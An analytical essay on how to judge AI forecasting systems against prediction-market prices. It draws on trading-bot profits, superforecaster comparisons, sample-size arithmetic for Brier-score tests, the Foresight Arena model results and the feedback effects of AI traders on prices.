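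Building forecasting bots has become more popular. FutureSearch lists 111 entrants in a two-week Metaculus bot contest in early June 2026 and 407 in another that began in mid-October. Most of them may never trade, but a few capable rivals are enough to remove a profit. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and has a 60% chance of paying out. The first bot to notice buys until the price reaches 58 cents. A second bot with the same forecast would pay 59.7 cents including Kalshi's fee, leaving an expected profit of 0.3 cents. Profits can therefore fall because prices have become more accurate, even if the bots forecast as well as ever.

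### Knowledge, labor and weak counterparties

Some trading programs make money without forecasting anything. A bot described by Cryptonewz (2026) made nearly $150,000 from 8,894 trades on short-term cryptocurrency contracts. It bought both Yes and No when the two together briefly cost less than a dollar, for a typical gain of 1.5% to 3%, or about $17 per trade. These markets usually had only $5,000 to $15,000 on offer on each side. Schwarz says that most AI systems making money on Polymarket do this kind of arbitrage, post offers to earn the spread, or trade on news before others do.

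Summer's history suggests that better models contributed to his profits. According to Agarwal, Summer first built a forecasting tool on GPT-4 and abandoned it because it made mathematical errors, then rebuilt it in 2025 with much better results. But a model that makes fewer arithmetic mistakes does not necessarily know more about the world. Agarwal calls an ordinary language model "a poor forecaster" and credits Preseen's strength partly to the data it collects, which include satellite images, government purchasing records and the flight patterns of diplomats. Traders who lack those data are at a disadvantage, however widely they have read. It is unclear how much of the data Preseen was already collecting when Summer was trading.

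FutureSearch tentatively concludes that accuracy in forecasting company finances comes mostly from research, because its system spends most of its tokens on learning about the present. However, the steps that use the most tokens may not be the ones that contribute most to accuracy. FutureSearch estimates that one analysis of the S&P 500 costs at least $10,000 and would take human experts at least 1,000 hours. Its *Find Profitable Prediction Market Trades* advises users to treat its forecasts as a way to choose markets for human research, "not a fully automated trading loop."

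Before forecasting, FutureSearch's system discards markets where insiders may know the answer, along with sports and cryptocurrency markets, where specialists have better data. This is a sensible response to the problem that Milgrom and Stokey described, since a willing seller is less likely to know more than the buyer in a market without insiders. But any profits would then come from selected markets, so they would not show that the system could beat prices in general.

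A profit can be credited to broad knowledge only if a competent person with the same documents and enough time would not have made the same trade. None of these companies has published a comparison that tests this. Summer's explanation of why he can't repeat his gain makes labor and weak counterparties a more likely source of it than broad knowledge. A program can use up a backlog of neglected mistakes in a few months, but a trader with superior knowledge would keep finding new events to bet on, at least until rivals caught up.

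## What matching or beating a price shows about forecasting ability

Trading profits are a poor measure of forecasting ability because they may come from diligence or careless opponents. Comparing a system's accuracy with the price avoids that problem, but a system can match the price by looking it up, without knowing anything about the event.

### Drawing level on interest rates

In July 2026, the Financial Times tested an AI forecasting system on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024, with controls to keep out later information. According to Good Judgment, the system did about as well as the market. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, also reports that AI matches the market on these decisions but does not beat it.

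The system's explanations suggest that it matched the market by drawing on market prices. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had relied heavily on market trackers. A week before the September 2025 meeting, it listed Polymarket and FedWatch as its starting points. FedWatch, a tool from the exchange operator CME, converts the prices of interest rate futures into probabilities. A system that copied these prices exactly would also have matched the market. Running the system again with the trackers blocked, as Bridgewater did in its live test, would show how well it forecasts without them.

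The Financial Times concluded that the system can't yet tell where the market is wrong. That may be true, but the test was small. It covered at most about 14 Fed meetings, since the Fed schedules eight a year.

Forecasters also have little room to beat the market just before a Fed meeting. Fortune (2026) describes a study in which Kalshi's markets correctly predicted the decision at every meeting, while professional forecasters were wrong once. If a price implies a 95% chance of the eventual decision, its squared error is 0.0025, and even a perfect forecast could improve on it only by that amount. Weeks earlier, prices are further from certainty, so a forecaster could improve on them more.

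### Superforecasters against the market

Good Judgment argues that its forecasters have the judgment the AI lacked. Before the Fed's September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was briefly below 90%. The Fed cut rates. But a forecast of 100% has a better expected Brier score than one of 92% only if the true chance is above 96%, and one cut cannot show that the chance was that high.

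*Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, by Karvetski, is the company's larger comparison and covers 25 meetings of four central banks. With scores averaged by meeting, the superforecasters got 0.102 and Polymarket got 0.126 (lower is better). The superforecasters also scored better on 76% of the 1,756 daily forecasts. But the roughly 70 forecasts for each meeting all depend on one decision, so the effective sample size is much closer to 25 than to 1,756.

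Some of the evidence comes from outside Good Judgment. The Financial Times found superforecasters 30% more accurate than futures on Fed decisions in 2024 and 2025, as quoted in Good Judgment's *Alternative data*. A later article, quoted in Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar*, reported that they had also been ahead in 2023. If Polymarket simply tracked the futures, as Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Fed* says, the superforecasters beat the same price in both comparisons, so neither result adds much to the other.

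If the superforecasters' advantage on interest rates is real, it was possible to forecast rates better than the market did, and the AI failed to do so. Matching the price would then show the AI's own limits rather than how well anyone could forecast.

Good Judgment's newest result is from the 2026 Senate elections. On the day before the vote, its forecasts for 16 races had a Brier score of 0.086, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket. Alaska was still undecided when Good Judgment published these figures, which assumed that Mary Peltola would win. She did, according to Hanson (2026), in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*. The published probabilities show where the lead of 0.015 came from:

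| Race | Superforecasters' chance for the winner | Polymarket's chance for the winner | Contribution to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.0059 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.0036 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.0028 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.0023 |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.0012 |
| Other 11 races | | | about −0.001 |

If the Republicans had held Iowa and South Carolina, the lead would have disappeared. Democrats won all five named races in an election where they did better nationally than most forecasters expected. Going into election day, Polymarket gave them a 76% chance of winning the Senate (Morris, 2026, *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*), and they ended up with 56 seats. The superforecasters may therefore have made one good judgment about the national mood that was counted in all five races.

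Good Judgment sells these forecasts and chooses which comparisons to publish. But it sent the Senate forecasts to subscribers before the election, so it could not have adjusted them afterward.

### How many questions a comparison needs

The superforecasters' result on ForecastBench gives a way to estimate how large a test should be. Their lead over the price had a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354 on 57 questions, according to Dominus. Half the width of that interval, 0.0169, is 1.96 standard errors, so the standard error is 0.0086. Multiplying by √57 gives a standard deviation of about 0.065 for the score difference on a single question.

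To have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about

n = (2.8 × 0.065 / advantage)²

independent questions, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the 80% chance.

| True advantage in Brier score | Independent questions needed | Years of Fed meetings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 83 | 10 |
| 0.01 | about 330 | 41 |
| 0.005 | about 1,300 | 166 |

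A test with 14 Fed meetings could reliably detect only an advantage of at least about 0.05, more than twice Cassi's lead on ForecastBench. With 16 independent Senate races, the smallest advantage it could reliably detect is 0.045, three times the lead that Good Judgment reported.

The spread of 0.065 isn't a constant. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that for an event with true chance q, the standard deviation of the score difference is

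2 × |forecast − price| × √(q(1 − q))

Forecasters whose forecasts are further from the price therefore need more questions to show the same advantage. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's estimate of 350 questions for an advantage of 0.02 is higher than the 83 in the table mainly because they assume forecasts 15 points from the price, on events with an even chance. A forecaster who stays close to the price has less luck to average out, but usually has a smaller advantage too.

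For the earlier example of a 41-cent contract with a true chance of 46%, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.05. With the 1,600 questions estimated for that example using the two-standard-error rule, a study would have only about an even chance of detecting the advantage. It would need about 3,100 questions for an 80% chance.

### Better odds or better sorting

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also ran a live test, Foresight Arena, from January to April 2026. Five models forecast about 350 high-volume Polymarket contracts, roughly seven in each of 50 rounds. The models could search the web and see the current price and its recent history. Each had to submit an encrypted forecast before a deadline, so nobody could copy it or change it later.

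A forecaster can beat a price through better calibration or through better resolution, meaning a sharper separation of events that happen from events that do not. The advantage over the price is the gain in resolution plus the reduction in the calibration penalty:

| Model | Advantage over the price | Gain in resolution | Gain from calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.0049 | +0.0072 | −0.0028 |
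| GPT-5.2 | +0.0041 | +0.0054 | −0.0044 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.0034 | +0.0006 | +0.0028 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.0015 | +0.0004 | −0.0007 |
| GLM-4.7 | −0.0077 | −0.0104 | +0.0016 |

A forecaster can improve calibration without knowing anything about the event. For example, if longshots are overpriced, forecasting slightly below the market price on every longshot improves calibration. Improving resolution usually requires knowing something about particular events, so Claude's pattern would be better evidence of forecasting ability than Gemini's.

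This split is only approximate, though, because the two gains are calculated from forecasts sorted into ten groups and do not add up exactly to the advantage. For GPT-5.2 they add up to only 0.0010, which leaves most of its advantage unexplained. None of the three positive advantages is statistically significant. Claude's has a standard error of 0.0036 and a p-value of 0.18.

There is stronger evidence that Claude added information to the price. Its standard error and the formula above imply that its forecasts were typically about 7.5 points from the price. If those differences had been random noise, Claude's expected score would have been 0.075², or about 0.0056, worse than the price's. It scored 0.0049 better than the price, almost three standard errors better than the result expected from noise. The same rough calculation gives similar results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini. GLM-4.7 and Grok 4.1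 scored worse than the price by about as much as expected from random noise. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also describe these two as following the price with added noise.

The models did best on cryptocurrency, where four of the five beat the price, and worst on geopolitics, where none did. But the geopolitics result comes from six rounds, or about 42 contracts. If results vary as much as Claude's did, a test that size would usually miss any advantage below about 0.03.

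### Weak prices and the limit set by chance

Beating a price is more impressive when the price was accurate. A New York Times analysis found that FiftyPlusOne, a statistical election model, was better calibrated than Kalshi and Polymarket in the 2026 midterms, according to the model's makers (Morris 2026, *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*). The model forecasts only elections. Its success shows that its makers are good at interpreting polls and similar data, and that traders had not fully used the information such a model provides. A language model that beat the same prices might have done so by reading election models' published forecasts.

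A very good price has the opposite problem, because nobody can beat it by much. If an event has a true chance q, a forecast f has an expected Brier score of

q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

Only the second term measures the forecaster's error, because the first comes from chance and no forecaster can reduce it. Suppose that every event in a test has a true chance of 70%. Someone who knows this and always says 70% scores 0.21, which is the best anyone could expect. On ForecastBench's index that is 54, only slightly above the 50 for always answering 50%.

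Harford describes the superforecasters' 68.9 on that index as much better than guesswork and much worse than omniscience. But a score of 100, which represents omniscience, would require knowing every outcome in advance. The best achievable score might be 95 or 72, and the results cannot show which, because nobody observes the true probabilities of the events.

The same uncertainty affects Foresight Arena, where the price had a Brier score of 0.1995. If prices were typically off by 7 points, a perfect forecaster would have scored only 0.0049 better, which equals Claude's advantage. If they were off by 14 points, a perfect forecaster would have scored 0.0196 better, and Claude would have achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement.

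How predictable an event is also depends on what a forecaster can find out. Traders may be uncertain about a rate decision when several members of the Fed's committee already know how they will vote. Likewise, satellite images or car registrations can help predict part of what looked like luck. A system that forecasts as well as public news allows may therefore still improve with better data.

Better data will improve forecasts of some events only a little. A reader commenting at Astral Codex Ten argued that chaotic systems limit AI and human forecasters equally, since nobody can measure the systems' starting conditions perfectly. For example, if a small measurement error doubles every two days, measuring twice as precisely extends a useful forecast by only two days. The argument applies better to the weather than to a Senate race, where much of the uncertainty is about what voters already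 think.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are computer scientists who doubt that superintelligent AI is near. As Alexander quotes them, they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They expect the limit of accuracy to be close to what people already achieve because, they argue, most of the remaining error on such events is irreducible.

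Alexander generally disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan but has not found a decisive refutation of this prediction. He proposes treating it as a test. If AI matches the best humans at forecasting and stops there, Kapoor and Narayanan may also be right about persuasion and research. If AI far surpasses the best humans, he thinks people should worry that it will do the same with other skills. He expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

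So far, the results fit the prediction. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson found no statistically significant difference between the best bots and Metaculus's professional forecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July that bots had reached parity with superforecasters. But bots reached this level only recently, so the results would look the same if they were about to pass it. A year before writing *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville argued that the best language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but by August 2026 he thought they were close.

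Two years could be enough to detect a moderate lead on Metaculus. A team that correctly gives an event a 70% chance, against opponents who give it 80%, gains 2.8 points on average. If scores vary as much as they did in spring 2026, detecting that lead would take about 340 questions, or three to four seasons. Detecting a lead half as large would take four times as long. Only some of the questions are about geopolitics, so testing the prediction would take longer.

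A plateau would also have more than one possible explanation. Human forecasters might be near the limit set by chance, as Kapoor and Narayanan believe, or AI systems might be relying too much on prices and human forecasts to outperform them. Even if chance is the explanation, the plateau would be little evidence of a limit on persuasion or research. An election's odds can be close to 50/50 however well someone understands it, but that doesn't limit how persuasive an argument can be or how quickly a researcher can find a proof.

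### Questions without a price

The people who would benefit most from AI forecasts often have questions that no market covers. Exchanges favor events that settle soon and clearly, while a government may want to know what a policy would do over ten years.

Some of those questions are conditional, asking how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. Markets on such questions are awkward to run because the exchange has to refund everyone if the condition is not met. About a year before Alexander wrote *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to think AI is still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but expect it to improve gradually. The institute is working on a new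 test.

Good conditional forecasts can still mislead someone who wants to know about causes. Suppose the economy has a 50% chance of being weak before an election, and the winner has no effect on it at all:

| Economy before the election | Democrats' chance of winning | Chance of a bad economy the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 60% |
| Strong | 40% | 20% |

In this example, a correct forecaster would give a bad economy a 47% chance if the Democrats win and a 30% chance if they lose, only because a weak economy helps the Democrats. To remove this gap, the forecaster has to compare a Democratic win with a loss separately for a weak and a strong economy. Ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations to forecast, which is unrealistic for people but feasible for an AI.

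Nobody can rerun an election to check a causal forecast, so the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can load a saved position, change one thing and play on from there many times. This lets them measure the true effect of that change, although skill at forecasting a game may not carry over to politics.

Long-range questions are hard to test because they take so long to settle. Good Judgment noted in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the ForecastBench questions settled by April 2026 were mostly those with the shortest horizons. Alexander asked two AI systems whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance and Preseen's gave 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three may have started from the same base rates and could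 be wrong together. If 7% is right, showing that it is better than 8.8% would take about 6,300 independent questions like this one.

The usual forecasting skill seems not to carry over to AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. This miss proves little by itself, because events that well-calibrated forecasters give a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. But Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which looks like a bias, though some experts disagree that there is a problem. He rejected the two systems' forecasts of 1% and 2.2% for a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, partly because he thought the question was too different from those they had been tested on.

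Hatch argues that geopolitics, emerging technology and strategic risk are the hard cases, because data are sparse and choosing the right question is a large part of the work. He says nobody has compared AI with superforecasters on such questions under equal conditions. His company benefits from doubt about whether AI can match superforecasters, but it has invited the leading AI developers to a contest on the same questions, and none had accepted when he wrote.

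A system that relies on market prices will probably lose the most accuracy when it moves to questions without them. Bridgewater's live test is encouraging because its system, which couldn't see prices, did about as well as the market. However, traders had chosen to bet on those events, and journalists had covered many of them.

### When AI traders help set the price

AI traders now help set market prices, so an AI's advantage over the price can shrink even if its forecasts stay the same. Suppose human traders alone would price a contract at 40 cents, while an AI correctly estimates the chance at 50%. The AI's expected Brier score is 0.01 better than that price's. If AI traders push the price to 45 cents, the same forecast is only 0.0025 better, and detecting the advantage takes about four times as many questions. If they push it to 50 cents, the AI only matches the price.

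If a market price is a weighted average of AI forecasts, with weight a, and human forecasts, with weight 1 − a, the gap between the AI forecast and the price is 1 − a times the gap between the AI and human forecasts. The squared gap is (1 − a)² times as large. Matching the market in 2028 could therefore be more impressive than narrowly beating it in 2024, because AI forecasts may have more weight in the price by then. To measure progress, researchers would need a standard that AI traders had not influenced, such as forecasts from people who use neither AI nor market prices.

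AI traders could also make prices worse if they treat the price as independent evidence. Suppose a bot's research points to 60%, but its forecast weights that research at only 20% and the current price at 80%. If the price is 40 cents, its forecast is 44%, and it buys until the price reaches 44 cents. A second copy with the same research starts from the new price, arrives at 47.2%, and buys too. A third reaches 49.8%. With enough copies, the price approaches 60 cents, even though each one gives the research a weight of only 20%, because each copy counts research that the price already reflects.

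If the research is wrong, a price near 60 cents will seem to confirm it, and the bots will score nearly as well as the market when tested against the price. The system in the Financial Times test used Polymarket as a starting point, so if similar systems trade there, their forecasts partly depend on one another's trades. People or models with different information could then earn money by correcting the shared mistake. Alexander expects that if AI keeps improving, smart humans will no longer be able to profit consistently, and bots will compete with one another for sports fans' money. A bot could then forecast far better than any person and still not beat the price, because its rivals would be just as good.
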